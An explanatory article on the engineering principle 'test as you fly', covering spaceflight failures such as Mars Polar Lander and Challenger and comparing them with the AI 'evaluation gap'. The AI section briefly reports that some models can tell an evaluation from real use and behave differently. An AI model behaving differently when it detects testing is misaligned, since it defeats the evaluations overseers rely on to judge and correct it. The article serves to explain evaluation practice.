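# Test as you fly: matching test conditions to conditions of use in engineering and AI

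## What the principle says and where it came from

"Test as you fly," or "test like you fly," is the rule that engineers should test a system in the form, and under the conditions, in which people will use it. The rule took shape in spaceflight, where repairs are difficult and one untested detail can end a mission. Developers of artificial intelligence now face a similar problem, because an AI system can do well in every test before its release and then behave differently once the public has it.

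The rule has three parts. Engineers should test the article that will fly, not a prototype or an earlier build. They should test it as it will fly, with the same parts connected and the events in the same order. They should not then fly it in conditions beyond those tested. The third part explains the longer form of the slogan, "test as you fly, fly as you test".

A repaired article is no longer quite the one that was tested. Before the Space Shuttle mission STS-93 in 1999, technicians used pins to plug two damaged oxygen tubes in one of Columbia's engines. They treated this as a standard repair and did not fire the engine on the ground again. In flight, a pin came out and damaged the engine's nozzle. In earlier ground tests, 19 such pins had come out, all but one on the first firing, according to Gill, Gurecki and colleagues in *The Test Like You Fly and Test What You Fly Approach*. Another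 ground firing would very likely have shown whether these two would hold.

Aviation has a practice similar to the ban on flying beyond the test. Every aircraft has an envelope, the range of speeds and heights within which its designers know it can operate. If it flies too fast, its structure may fail; if it flies too slowly, it stalls; and if it flies too high, the air is too thin. Test pilots widen the envelope carefully, and an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2023) proposed that testers of AI systems do the same. For spacecraft, White (2010) put the principle more strictly in *Test Like You Fly*, saying that a system should never encounter an expected operation, environment or stress, or a combination of them, for the first time in flight.

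Engineers do not quite agree on whether the definition should include margin, though both sides want tests that match the mission and tests that go beyond its conditions. NASA's *Test as You Fly, Fly as You Test, and Demonstrate Margin* (2002), written after the loss of Mars Polar Lander, defines the rule as ground tests that accurately reflect the planned mission "plus margin", so engineers test under conditions somewhat harsher than those of the flight. White treats margin tests as a separate category because shaking a part harder than any rocket would can show that it is tough, but not whether it will do its job in sequence with everything else on board.

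### Meeting the requirements and doing the mission

*Test Like You Fly Process Guide for Space, Launch, and Ground Systems* (White and Tilney, 2016) explains why engineers need such a rule. The guide comes from the Aerospace Corporation, a research organisation that works for the US military's space programmes. It separates two questions that test teams often treat as one: whether the system meets its requirements, and whether the system, with the people and ground equipment that run it, can accomplish the mission. A requirement is a written, checkable statement about the product, for example about a camera's resolution or an antenna's gain. White and Tilney cite several missions that met all their requirements on the ground but failed soon after launch.

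Each requirement usually describes one property, and engineers check the requirements one at a time. In the ordinary functional test that White describes, an engineer sends a command to one unit, notes the response and moves on to the next, perhaps in alphabetical order. In flight, many tasks run at once, out of step with one another, for months. Some faults appear only under those conditions, such as two programs that clash over timing, a memory leak that matters only after a long run, or a clock that passes its maximum value and starts again from zero.

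The people who draw up requirements start from what the end user wants to receive, and seldom from how operators will run the system hour by hour. White and Tilney remark that the fundamental requirement, "it shall work", is usually absent.

Even tests that look realistic can differ greatly from the mission. To check that a spacecraft will survive the noise of launch, engineers put it in a chamber and play a constant spectrum of sound for 60 seconds, equally loud from every side. A real ascent can last as long as 60 minutes. The noise rises and falls, jolts interrupt it as the stages separate, and the buildings at the launch site make it uneven. In the thermal chamber the spacecraft goes through four to eight cycles of heat and cold, but in orbit it may go through thousands. White and Tilney accept these tests as ways to prove a design or expose bad workmanship, but they object when managers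 read a pass as evidence that the mission will work.

The best worked example in White's 2010 report is the March 1990 launch of the Intelsat 603 satellite on a commercial Titan rocket. The previous Titan in the series had carried two satellites, but this one carried only one. An engineer marked up a draft to change which of two positions, forward or aft, should receive the command to separate. The change never reached the final specification, and the hardware group designed a wiring harness that did not match it. Before launch the team ran its generic test, which activated both positions, so the miswired unit appeared to work. In flight the satellite failed to separate from the second stage. The launch team had to release it from its own motor and leave it in a low orbit until a shuttle crew brought up a replacement motor. If the team had tested with only the commands for that flight, the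 fault would have shown up in the factory.

That case is persuasive because there is an identifiable test that would have caught the error. White's cases are weaker as a body of evidence because they are failures selected afterwards, and nobody has compared them with the number of missions that skipped such tests and flew without trouble. White claims only that the likelihood of these failures "may have decreased".

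The older kind of test is still useful because an engineer in a laboratory can vary one thing at a time and so learn what causes what. A realistic rehearsal varies everything together, so it can reveal that something is wrong without showing why. White therefore presents realistic rehearsal as a complement to functional and performance tests. Some conditions, such as weightlessness, cannot be fully rehearsed on the ground. For those, she advises engineers to "worry (or do risk management)", which in practice means recording each gap as a test exception and judging what problems it might hide.

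### From the Saturn V to a written procedure

NASA applied part of the idea long before the slogan became standard. In 1963 Wernher von Braun's team at the Marshall Space Flight Center planned to test the Saturn V Moon rocket in steps, first with a live first stage carrying inert upper stages, then with two live stages, and so on. George Mueller, who took over NASA's Office of Manned Space Flight that September, overruled them. His memo of 31 October, *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule* (Mueller, 1963), directed that the first Saturn V fly with all its stages live and a complete spacecraft on top. Engineers called this "all-up" testing.

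Mueller mostly wanted to save time and money. The stepwise plan might have needed four flights and an extra year, and the government wanted a landing before the decade ended. But he also disliked what he called "dead-end" testing, meaning tests of hardware that would need major changes before being used on a mission. This objection fits the rule, because a Saturn V with dummy upper stages is not the rocket that would be used.

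The engineers at Marshall had a serious argument against him, which one of them recalled in *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*. The old rocketeers had learned the hard way never to introduce more than one major change between flight tests. If a rocket with one new stage explodes, its builders know where to look, but they may not if all the stages are new. NASA partly made up for this with instruments, scheduling 4,098 in-flight measurements for the first flight, by the count in *Apollo 4*. It also tested heavily on the ground. Each first-stage engine ran for an average of 650 seconds on a test stand before a flight that would use it for about 150.

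The rehearsal of the full countdown took three weeks instead of the planned one or so, because almost everything went wrong at some point. On the first stage, several propellant valves opened at once instead of in sequence. Nobody had ever connected all these parts before. The rocket flew successfully on 9 November 1967. One success cannot show that the policy was safe, but the policy did spare NASA several flights that would have served only as tests.

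The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because a joint in the right-hand solid rocket booster failed. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal that joint. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found in its *Report to the President* (1986) that NASA had never required its contractor, Morton Thiokol, to set up the qualification motor as it would be in flight, and that Thiokol fired the motors lying on their sides although they fly upright.

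Some of the reassurance had come from a test that stood in for flight. Engineers cut 0.125 inches out of an O-ring, put it under 3,000 pounds per square inch of pressure, and found that it still sealed. A NASA manager compared the 0.125 inches with 0.053 inches, the worst erosion then seen in the joints of the booster's casing, and spoke of a safety factor of two and a half. In April 1985, an O-ring in a different joint, at the booster's nozzle, lost 0.171 inches in flight and failed to seal.

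Challenger's last launch was colder than any earlier shuttle flight. The O-rings had suffered heat damage on three of the 20 earlier flights with joints at 66°F (19°C) or above, and on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below. The managers who discussed the launch the night before looked only at flights with damage, and those flights alone don't show the pattern. Thiokol had at first advised in writing against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest flight so far. The Presidential Commission found that Thiokol's managers then withdrew the advice despite continuing opposition from their own engineers.

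The commission told NASA to change the joint. In *Implementation of the Recommendations* (1986), NASA committed to running tests that would duplicate the actual launch loads as closely as feasible and cover the full range of operating conditions. It also began a study of whether to fire the test motors upright. These steps cover all three parts of the rule, though the document doesn't use the slogan. Better tests alone might not have saved the crew, because the commission traced the accident partly to a failure to understand and respond to facts that Thiokol and NASA already had from testing.

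The slogan itself was in print by 14 March 2000. NASA had lost Mars Climate Orbiter, Mars Polar Lander and the two small Deep Space 2 probes within a few months in 1999, and its administrator set up the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (2000) to find out why. The team judged that the Deep Space 2 project had strayed from the "proven practice" of "test-as-you-fly, fly-as-you-test". Since the team called the practice proven, engineers must have known the phrase before then, but it is unclear who coined it.

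The team also explained why capable people had ignored a rule they knew. The project that produced both the orbiter and Mars Polar Lander cost about $190 million, roughly the price of the single Mars Pathfinder mission, and the team thought it underfunded by at least 30 per cent. The launch date, rocket, scientific payload and budget were all fixed, so the project could adjust only how much risk it took, and testing suffered. The team was willing to accept the risk that comes with new technology, but not the risk of dropping a sound principle to save money.

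The Aerospace Corporation then turned the slogan into a procedure. Its engineers had written a handbook chapter in 2006, and in May 2008 people from government and industry met near Denver to agree on a method, which White published in January 2010. Vocabulary was an early obstacle. White listed more than twenty labels in use and warned against calling a six-hour test "days in the life". Some people thought "test as you fly" meant testing while in flight. A programme's claim to follow the rule therefore meant little unless somebody checked what its staff were doing.

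In the version that White and Tilney later set out, engineers use the plan for how the mission will run to design tests that can catch mission-ending flaws, then assess the risk of whatever they could not test. NASA staff are now adapting this for the Artemis Moon programme, which is harder to test than the Saturn V was. Many of its parts launch separately and, as Gill and colleagues point out, would be brought together for the first time in space unless engineers did this on the ground first.

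### AI evaluation and the "evaluation gap"

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data rather than from rules written by programmers. A language model, the kind behind chatbots, learns from text to produce text. Developers cannot learn what a model can do by reading its code, so they have to test it. An evaluation is any test of what a model can do or how it behaves, usually run before release. A benchmark is an evaluation with the same tasks and scoring rule for every model, so that people can compare models. Deployment is the release of a model into real use.

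A benchmark is much like a requirements test, and deployment is like the mission. The benchmark isolates one ability and scores it under controlled conditions.

People working on AI policy now call the mismatch between test conditions and conditions of use the "evaluation gap". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the failure of tests before deployment to predict reliably how a model will behave in the real world and what risks it will bring. The report reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI for governments. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated the members of its advisory panel. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, paraphrases the finding as current techniques "often fail to anticipate real-world performance".

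Spaceflight engineers would recognise the complaint, but they have an advantage. White observes that before anyone can test like you fly, they need to know how the mission will be flown. A satellite has a document that describes this, but a general-purpose model does not, because its users decide what it is for, many of them after its release. Breaking Defense called testing every possible use and abuse of an AI system "a virtually infinite task". So AI developers have to choose which conditions of use to reproduce, and they can go wrong in several ways.

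A developer may test one build of a model and release another, or change the scaffold, the software that gives the model instructions, tools and memory, between testing and release. The environment and the order of events can also differ, as when a test covers one short task but the real job runs for days across connected systems. People may send the model a different mix of inputs from the one in the test, which researchers call distribution shift. The measure of success can also be wrong, so that a model earns a high score for something its users do not need.

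Finally, an AI system may be able to tell that it is being tested, which a satellite in a thermal chamber cannot do. Some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and behave differently, according to the safety report's press release, which AAP published as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

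## How engineers plan realistic tests and record the gaps

A test on the ground can reproduce only part of a mission, so engineers have to decide which parts to reproduce and keep track of the rest. White and Tilney set out a seven-step procedure for this. The test team needs mission designers, software developers and console operators to help carry it out, because the early steps are about how the system will operate and the testing comes later.

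| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the system and mission | Design documents, the operating plan, draft timelines | A timeline for each phase; a list of critical events, with the aim and conditions of each |
| 2. Find the faults that could end the mission | The critical events, reliability studies, contingency plans | Possible causes of each failure; a way to rule each one out; a list of causes with no such plan |
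| 3. Map the mission to tests | Critical events, possible faults, available equipment | Tests in order of priority; rejected tests, with reasons; critical events that no test covers |
| 4. Architect the tests | The chosen tests, the suppliers' duties, the schedule | An outline plan for each test, with its participants, equipment and place |
| 5. Design the tests | The outline plans | Detailed procedures; criteria for starting and passing; specific test exceptions |
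| 6. Run and evaluate the tests | The procedures | Results, fault reports, any new exceptions, plans for retesting |
| 7. Manage the remaining risk | Faults not ruled out, exceptions, untested events | Risks for managers to reduce or accept; sometimes a new test |

The steps overlap, and engineers repeat most of them as the design matures.

### One event through all seven steps

A satellite's separation from its rocket is a useful example because it happens only once, involves at least two companies, and can end the mission if it goes wrong.

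Engineers begin by writing down what happens before and after the event. As the rocket climbs, the satellite receives the launch signal, starts its timer, turns on its transmitters and monitors its own health. After separation, it must open its solar panels, turn them to the Sun and send data to the ground on its own. The rocket's builder sees the climb and the release into orbit as the whole mission, while the satellite's builder wants to know whether the satellite responds correctly to the rocket's signals. They will propose different tests of the same few minutes, so someone has to be responsible for the handover between rocket and satellite.

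The fault analysis borrows a method from accident investigators. After NASA lost two Mars missions in 1999, the managers of the next one, Mars Odyssey, noticed how efficiently the review teams found serious flaws that ordinary reviews had missed. Odyssey's lead spacecraft engineer suggested that the team meet before launch as if the mission had already failed. In a fault analysis, engineers name a disaster, such as a satellite that doesn't work when it reaches orbit, and work down through everything that could have caused it. The more common method, working out what happens if a single part breaks, can miss failures in which every part works but two act at the wrong moment.

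For separation, one branch of the analysis would be the miswiring that stranded Intelsat 603. *Space Vehicle Checklist for Assuring Adherence to "Test-Like-You-Fly" Principles* (Knight, 2009) lists others: the satellite may rotate too fast as it leaves the rocket, a sensor may fail, or the satellite may start with bad data or none. The team stops dividing a branch when further detail would not change the remedy. It then chooses inspection, analysis, demonstration or test to rule out each cause.

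When engineers map the event to tests, they ask four questions about each candidate test. Is it physically possible? Are the equipment and people available, and would the equipment obscure the result? Would the test reveal a fault if there were one? Is the result worth the cost and the risk? White and Tilney think that ejecting a real payload at the end of a rocket firing on a test stand would probably be feasible but not practical.

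So the team would split the separation into several tests. One test on Knight's checklist physically separates the satellite from the adapter that joins it to the rocket, and pulls out the connecting cable. In another, engineers could send the real separation commands through the satellite's own wiring and software, and in a third they could simulate its motion after release. White (2008), in *"Test Like You Fly" Philosophy Applied to Ground Segment Testing*, made an illustrative chart of 13 mission events against seven test conditions. She marked separation "can" for six conditions, including environment and timing, but only "should" for configuration. For finding the Sun, she marked the environment "can't".

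Engineers also choose how much of the system to include in each test. Testing one part early, when repairs are cheap, can reveal flaws that are invisible once the part is inside a satellite. Testing the whole system can reveal how the parts interfere with one another.

The test architect, who may be one person or a team, has the authority to decide who takes part in a test, what they use, and where and when it happens. For a separation test, the architect's main task is to bring the real adapter, the final software and the operators together before the satellite leaves the factory. Operators and ground equipment have often been ready later than the spacecraft. The architect may be able to save money by adding mission-like conditions to a test already scheduled.

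Next the designers write the procedure. They would start the separation test with the satellite as it would be at that point in the climb, with its clock already running, and continue past the release signal until the panels had opened and the satellite had made contact with the ground. They would also run variations based on Knight's fault cases, and another with a switch to the backup computer.

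A test that ends too early can miss a serious fault. The builders of STEP Mission 1, a small American research satellite, simulated one 102-minute orbit many times in a vacuum chamber, resetting the clock to zero after each. The managers then paid for a continuous 12-hour run. About 20 minutes after the second perigee, the lowest point of the orbit, data from the secondary instruments began to overwrite data from the main instrument. The earlier runs had stopped too soon to show this fault, and controllers could not have corrected it once the satellite was in orbit.

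During the test, the people who will fly the mission should use the mission's own procedures and ground station. Otherwise many of the faults they find will be in the factory's test equipment. They also have to look closely at the results. White and Tilney describe a rocket that failed because a mistake in a software update left a valve open. The launch team had rehearsed three times without noticing the valve. After a separation test, engineers need to check that the right command reached the right connector, or they could repeat the Intelsat 603 mistake.

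Last, the team compares the possible faults with the ways the tests differed from flight. Engineers can't release a full-size satellite into weightlessness in a factory, which limits how well they can test whether it will rotate too fast. They must rule out that fault another way, such as by analysis, or pass the risk to managers, who can pay for more work or accept it.

White and Tilney tell teams not to judge these critical faults by how likely they seem. They argue that a flaw either exists or does not, so its probability should count as 50 per cent. This is poor statistics, since two possible outcomes need not be equally likely. They have a better practical argument, that the flaws that destroyed earlier missions had all looked improbable and that a manager can dismiss almost any flaw by guessing a low enough probability. But the evidence from those missions again comes only from failures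 and leaves out the improbable flaws that turned out not to exist.

### Test exceptions and how to score them

A test exception is a recorded gap between a test and the mission. Some exceptions come from physics, and others from engineering limits or a decision to save money. Something present only in the test also counts, such as factory power used in place of the satellite's own.

Test equipment hid the fault that destroyed NASA's WIRE, an infrared telescope launched in March 1999. A chip in the unit that fired the satellite's explosive devices gave false signals for a few thousandths of a second when it was switched on after hours without power. In component tests, engineers never left the chip off for long enough, and they used a power supply whose voltage rose too slowly for the false signals to do any harm. In system tests, they used a simulator with a delay of 23 milliseconds, which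 missed the false signals because they ended within 14. In orbit, the power came on quickly after weeks off, and the false signals released the telescope's cover too early. The frozen hydrogen that cooled the instrument escaped, which ended the mission. Engineers would have had no reason to think the simulator's delay was important unless they already suspected the chip.

If engineers used standard environmental tests as rehearsals for flight, they would have to list many exceptions besides the steady noise and the small number of thermal cycles. Engineers may need eight hours to pump the air out of a chamber, while a rocket leaves most of the atmosphere behind in minutes. A satellite in low orbit can pass between hot and cold in seconds, but the temperature in a chamber changes at a pace that suits the equipment and the engineers' checks. Solar panels usually stay folded because the chamber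 is too small or gravity would distort their movement.

Engineers can make such a test more realistic without building a new one. While the satellite is in the chamber, they can send it the commands operators would send once it is in orbit.

White and Tilney advise teams to record only the exceptions that they can credibly connect to a critical event or fault. This keeps the list short enough to use, but it covers only faults the team has already thought of. A team that knew nothing about WIRE's chip would have had no reason to record the simulator's delay.

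At a conference in January 2026, Gill and colleagues proposed a fuller record for NASA's Artemis Moon programme. Engineers would compare every planned test with the flight, write an exception for each gap, and work out whether the gap could harm the crew or the mission. They would then report the risk to the programme's managers and enter everything in a single database.

Engineers would also grade how closely each test matched the flight. For hardware, the grades are:

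- A: flight hardware connected to flight hardware;
- B: flight hardware connected to a high-fidelity emulator, which is a close working copy of the other side;
- C: a high-fidelity emulator connected to a commercial, off-the-shelf one;
- D: commercial emulators on both sides.

They would also grade software from A to D. A separate scale from A to C grades operations by whether the test includes all, some or none of the mission's events and procedures. Another covers characteristics such as signal delays and radio noise.

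If engineers tested separation with the real satellite and the real rocket hardware, they could give the test an A for hardware. If they only pulled the two apart, without any of the flight sequence, they might give it a C for operations. A test that connected the satellite to a good imitation of the rocket's electronics would get a B for hardware, but engineers might learn more from it if they ran the whole sequence. The grades show how closely a test resembles flight, and a poor grade on a minor connection may matter less than a B on a vital one. Engineers therefore also record, yes or no, whether each gap could affect the crew's safety or the mission's performance.

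Managers can reject an exception and demand a better test. Gill and colleagues point out that approving an exception does not reduce the risk. They want to avoid "normalization of deviance", in which people come to treat a departure from the rules as normal. They also want the grading to begin while engineers are still planning the tests, because managers in past programmes often accepted the gaps near the end, when they had little time or money left to close them. The method is still a proposal, so there is no evidence yet that it prevents failures.

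### What engineers have found in end-to-end tests

In the end-to-end tests that White and Tilney tabulate, ground controllers operated a spacecraft from their ground station while it was still in the factory. The table covers 50 tests on 23 spacecraft, some lasting weeks. Engineers had already checked the requirements and interfaces, but in these tests they still found about 174 faults serious enough to cut short the main mission. The figures in the table average 3.48 faults per test, though White and Tilney report 3.6.

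The number of faults found per test varies widely. On two NASA probes, MESSENGER and New Horizons, engineers found 67 of the faults in nine tests. The 40 European Space Agency (ESA) tests, on 20 spacecraft, averaged 2.6 faults each. ESA requires two such tests, six and three months before launch, each lasting one to two weeks. By comparison, engineers find four to six faults of this kind in a thermal vacuum test, the most productive environmental test.

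These figures are good evidence that a spacecraft can pass its requirements checks and still contain serious faults. They do not show how many missions the tests saved. Some of the faults might never have appeared in flight, and controllers might have corrected others by radio. A high count can mean a good test or a badly built spacecraft. There was also no comparison group, and another two weeks of ordinary testing might have found some of the same faults. White and Tilney do not compare the losses of similar spacecraft with and without end-to-end tests, which would be stronger evidence.

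Two cases illustrate the value of long tests. A US Air Force demonstration of one payload's mission, planned to last 72 hours, aborted in the 68th. Engineers traced the problems to flight software that had passed all the earlier tests, including its formal qualification, and fixed them before launch. A two-day test would have ended before the abort. Before the first flight of its Starliner capsule, in 2019, Boeing split a software test of roughly 48 hours into shorter pieces. On that flight, the capsule failed to dock with the space station.

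The International Space Station's US laboratory module is an even clearer example, because the engineers found out why their earlier testing had misled them. Before launch, they ran the module through a "day in the life" test. With the whole module powered up, they transferred files to and from the ground, operated the robotic workstation and used several crew laptops at once to put the greatest load on the flight computer. The main command computers crashed because their processors could not finish their tasks in time.

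The crash occurred because engineers had tested the flight software in a laboratory that simulated traffic on the module's data network inaccurately, so the software had never run under the real load. Because the crash happened on the ground, engineers had time to rework the software and test it again before the module flew. They also found that some planned experiments could not run together as intended, and changed the plans.

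### The case against more testing

Engineers do not try to test everything, because tests cost money, delay launches, take people away from other work and add wear to the hardware. Britton and Schaible (2011) note in *Spacecraft Testing Programs* that excessive testing may add unnecessary running time to equipment, and Knight warns engineers to choose simulated faults carefully so that they do not damage the spacecraft.

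Some realistic tests are impossible on Earth. Engineers generally cannot dock two complete spacecraft under gravity, so they join the docking mechanisms on a rig and rely on analysis for the rest. To rehearse a moonwalk, astronauts can hang from a machine that takes some of their weight, but it restricts their movements. They can also work in a pool, but they move more slowly in water than they would on the Moon. Artemis also has a scheduling problem, because one vehicle may launch before the vehicle it must meet is ready for testing. Finished hardware from different builders would probably be available together only in the last few months before a flight.

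Cost and schedule are the main reasons projects cut back on testing, according to the 14 testing experts whom Britton and Schaible interviewed. The group is too small for statistics, but the explanation is plausible. Major tests come at the end of development, when the project is already late and over budget, and they are among the few things left to cut. Managers may also be more optimistic than the engineers below them, partly because they know less about the technical details.

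Britton and Schaible reply that managers count the cost of testing but not the savings. If engineers find nothing, the test looks like wasted money, and if they find a fault, it looks like a delay. The accounts do not show what the fault would have cost in orbit. In many programmes they do not list testing as a separate item, so it is hard to work out whether a particular test was worthwhile.

Gill and colleagues go further and say that any test costs less than a later failure. That may well be true of one test and one lost spacecraft, but a programme pays for all its tests, and only some of them will prevent a failure. The argument therefore supports spending more on the tests that could reveal a fatal fault, which the fault analysis is meant to identify, rather than on testing for its own sake.

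The consequences also depend on whether anyone can make repairs. The large bearings that turn the space station's solar panels had to last 30 years. Their designers did not have the time or money to test them for that long, and there was no widely accepted way to speed up the test. In late 2007 the bearings became so hard to turn that controllers had to stop them. Astronauts were able to replace the worn parts and grease the bearings in orbit.

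Deep Space 2 offered no such chance. It consisted of two small probes that travelled to Mars with Mars Polar Lander in 1999 to test ten advanced technologies. They were to hit the ground at about 200 metres per second inside shells that would shatter. One part of each probe would bury itself up to a metre deep, while the other would stay on the surface and send back data. The surface part had to withstand a shock of about 60,000 times the force of gravity, so the impact was clearly a critical event.

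The original plan included an impact test of a complete, powered probe. The project dropped it midway because time was short and managers thought the test probe would be more useful in a non-destructive test, according to the *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed NASA's Mars programme. The engineers also could not test a whole probe inside its shell, because they had no suitable air gun to fire it. The engineers discussed the missing powered test at a risk review in June 1998, and senior managers at JPL and NASA headquarters agreed to do without it.

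So the managers knew about the largest exception and accepted it, as the seven-step process allows. But other gaps remained around the same event. Engineers had impact-tested eight battery cells from an earlier, similar batch, and one had suffered structural damage, but they tested none from the batch that flew. They analysed the antenna but never tried it in air as thin as that of Mars. The design also prevented them from checking that a probe still worked once it was inside its shell.

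Neither Deep Space 2 probe was heard from after reaching Mars. JPL's review board identified four plausible explanations but could not choose a probable cause, although it did so for Mars Polar Lander, which also disappeared without sending any data. An impact test might not have saved Deep Space 2, and the test probe might simply have broken. But the engineers would have learned something about which of the new technologies could survive, which was the purpose of the mission.

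JPL's board recommended that engineers who depart from "test as you fly" find other evidence, such as an independent check, and get senior managers' agreement. It did not conclude that every cheap project should return to older, more expensive methods. For any future probe of this kind, it wanted a powered test of at least one complete, flight-quality unit. It left the decision about the air gun to a cost-benefit study.

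## Testing the version that will be used

Mars Polar Lander, the spacecraft that carried the two Deep Space 2 probes, was due to land on 3 December 1999 and was never heard from again. The unfolding of its landing legs probably led to its destruction. Engineers had tested this step on the real spacecraft in June 1998, with the flight software running, but the wiring was wrong. They corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test, so the version that flew to Mars had never been through it.

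### The fault in the landing software

*Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, the report of JPL's review board, traces the fault step by step. The lander was to open its three legs at a height of about 1,500 metres, while still hanging from its parachute, and then descend on its engines. Each leg had a magnetic sensor that signalled when the foot touched the ground. The software had to cut the engines within 50 milliseconds of contact, or their thrust might tip the lander over, so a signal from any one leg was enough to shut them down.

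The designers knew that a faulty sensor could cut the engines too early, so they took precautions. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and counted a landing only after two positive readings in a row. It could not shut down the engines until the radar showed that the lander was 40 metres above the ground. At that height it also checked the sensors and ignored any that were already signalling a landing.

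The program tracked all this with six variables. The table gives their values for one leg during a false signal that lasts two readings, and again at the gate about a minute later.

| Variable | What it records | During the false signal | At 40 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touchdown Monitor | Whether monitoring has started | Started | Started |
| Last Touchdown Indicator | The previous reading | True | False |
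| Current Touchdown Indicator | The newest reading | True | False |
| Indicator State | Whether two readings in a row have signalled a landing | True | True |
| Indicator Health | Whether the sensor seems to work | Good | Good |
| Event Enabled | Whether the software may cut the engines | Disabled | Enabled |

While Event Enabled was on, the software cut the engines as soon as any leg's Indicator State was True and its Indicator Health was Good.

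The sensors tended to give a short false signal as the legs sprang open. If it lasted for two readings, the software set Indicator State to True. The readings went back to normal once the leg settled, but the program had no line to reset Indicator State to False. At 40 metres the health check passed the sensor as good, because it used only the latest readings. This met the last condition for cutting the engines. The lander, already falling at about 13 metres per second, would have dropped the rest of the way and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second (50 miles per hour).

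The engineers of the next lander, planned for 2001, fixed the fault with one line of code. It sets Indicator State to False every 10 milliseconds, just before the software compares the two latest readings, so the software does not retain a false signal after it ends.

The mistake began with the requirements. The programmers started reading the sensors about 12 minutes before the gate, because sudden changes in the computer's workload had caused trouble on other missions. The system requirements also prohibited the software from using the readings until the lander was near the ground, but this rule was missing from the software requirements. The programmers could therefore meet every software requirement and still write the faulty program. Their tests checked the same requirements. In one test they simulated a sensor stuck permanently on, and the software correctly ignored it, which gave them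 some confidence. They did not simulate a sensor that came on briefly and went off again.

Other people on the project had the missing information. A test of the legs on 16 June 1997 had shown the false signals. Two weeks later the programmers met to go through the landing code line by line, but the engineer responsible for the sensors was not there.

### How long a false signal had to last

The software read the sensors every 10 milliseconds, so a false signal of 20 milliseconds or more always covered two readings, and one shorter than 10 never did. For signals between 10 and 20 milliseconds, the result depended on when in the cycle the signal started. Suppose a signal lasts T milliseconds and the first reading comes u milliseconds after it starts. The signal can start at any point in the cycle, so u is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The next reading comes at u + 10, and the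 signal is still on if u + 10 is less than T. The probability of a false landing is therefore (T − 10)/10.

After the loss, engineers opened all three legs of the 2001 lander twice, in a vacuum chamber at Martian temperatures. This gave six signals.

| Test | Leg position | Length of signal (milliseconds) | Chance of counting as a landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0° | 12 | 20% |
| First | 120° | 26.5 | 100% |
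| First | 240° | 7.3 | 0% |
| Second | 0° | 16 | 60% |
| Second | 120° | 12 | 20% |
| Second | 240° | 25 | 100% |

JPL listed the 16-millisecond signal among those that would have cut the engines, although by this formula it would have done so only 60 per cent of the time. This doesn't affect the conclusion, because a signal from one leg was enough to cut the engines. Each test produced a signal longer than 20 milliseconds, so the lander would have crashed both times. If the legs' timings were independent, the chance of a crash without those long signals would still have been 20 per cent in the first test and 68 per cent in the second.

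These measurements came from a sister spacecraft. The board thought them more representative than those from Mars Polar Lander's own practice legs, which engineers had opened so many times that the signals might have changed. The flight legs were opening for only the third time when the lander reached Mars. But most tests on the practice and flight legs also gave signals long enough to stop the engines. Thomas Young, who chaired the independent team NASA set up, told reporters that the sensors had tripped in four of five tests on the 2001 lander (Harwood, 2000, *NASA orders sweeping changes after Mars failures*).

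There is no telemetry to confirm any of this, because by design the lander could not transmit from shortly before it separated from its carrier until after it had landed. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team could therefore say only that a premature shutdown was almost certain if the lander got as far as its final descent on engines. It might have lost control before then, landed on ground too rough for it, or ended up underneath its own parachute.

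### Why the test in June 1998 missed it

On 4 June 1998 the team opened the legs on the assembled spacecraft with the touchdown code running. False signals probably occurred, but none reached the computer because of an error in a wiring drawing. Technicians then pushed up on the footpads to imitate a landing, and the computer again registered nothing, which led the team to the wiring error. They rewired the sensors and pushed on the footpads again, and this time the computer registered a landing.

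The second push confirmed that the sensors could report a real landing. It could not reveal the false signal, which came from the jolt of the legs opening. JPL's board wrote that another leg test "might have detected" the fault, and "might" seems right. The legs would very probably have produced a long enough signal, but it would have changed only one stored value. The engineers would have noticed the problem only if they had inspected that value or continued the simulated descent through the 40-metre gate.

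Someone found the fault by accident after the lander was lost. During a test of the 2001 lander, an engineer pressed the simulated-touchdown button too early, realised the mistake and let go. The software later sent the command to shut down the engines anyway.

The investigators also found a second fault. If the lander received no commands for a set time, it was supposed to switch to its backup receiver. After landing, though, the software skipped this check until a new command arrived, which could never happen if the main receiver was broken. The timer also could never run out, because it was set to 24 hours and restarted whenever the lander woke from sleep, and the lander was never awake that long. The tests had apparently covered only the settings for the flight to Mars. Tests that ran past the landing began by sending the lander a command, so the software did not skip the check. This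 fault probably did not cause the loss, since the lander had another routine that could switch receivers. But it shows that a program may need to be tested again when its settings change.

### The engine pins on STS-93

Columbia flew on STS-93 in July 1999 with two pinned oxygen tubes in an engine that had not been test-fired with the pins in place. The case shows how people can stop testing a repair even when they know the rule. NASA's *Space Shuttle Independent Assessment Team* (2000) found that technicians had used 212 such pins during the programme. They normally pushed in the pin, checked for leaks, fired the engine on the ground and checked for leaks again. In November 1990 NASA flew STS-38 without the ground firing, and nothing went wrong. It also skipped the firing for nine more pins on five more missions.

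Panontin (2002), who had been the team's technical assistant, described the result in *Lessons from the Shuttle Independent Assessment* as a drift in which ground firing and flight "became interchangeable". She estimated that a new pin had a one in ten chance of coming out on its first firing, but the people who approved the flights did not know this figure. At that rate, ten new pins in a row would all hold about 35 per cent of the time, so the run of successful flights was weak evidence that the pins were safe.

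Earlier failures were reassuring too, because none of the 19 pins lost on the ground had damaged an engine. Romine, an engineer at Boeing's Rocketdyne division, explained why in *STS-93 SSME Nozzle Tube Rupture Investigation*. He modelled the path of a loose pin through the exhaust and estimated that it had about a one-in-ten chance of breaking a cooling tube in the nozzle. Combined with Panontin's figure, that gives about one damaged nozzle for every hundred new pins, so a programme could go years without seeing one.

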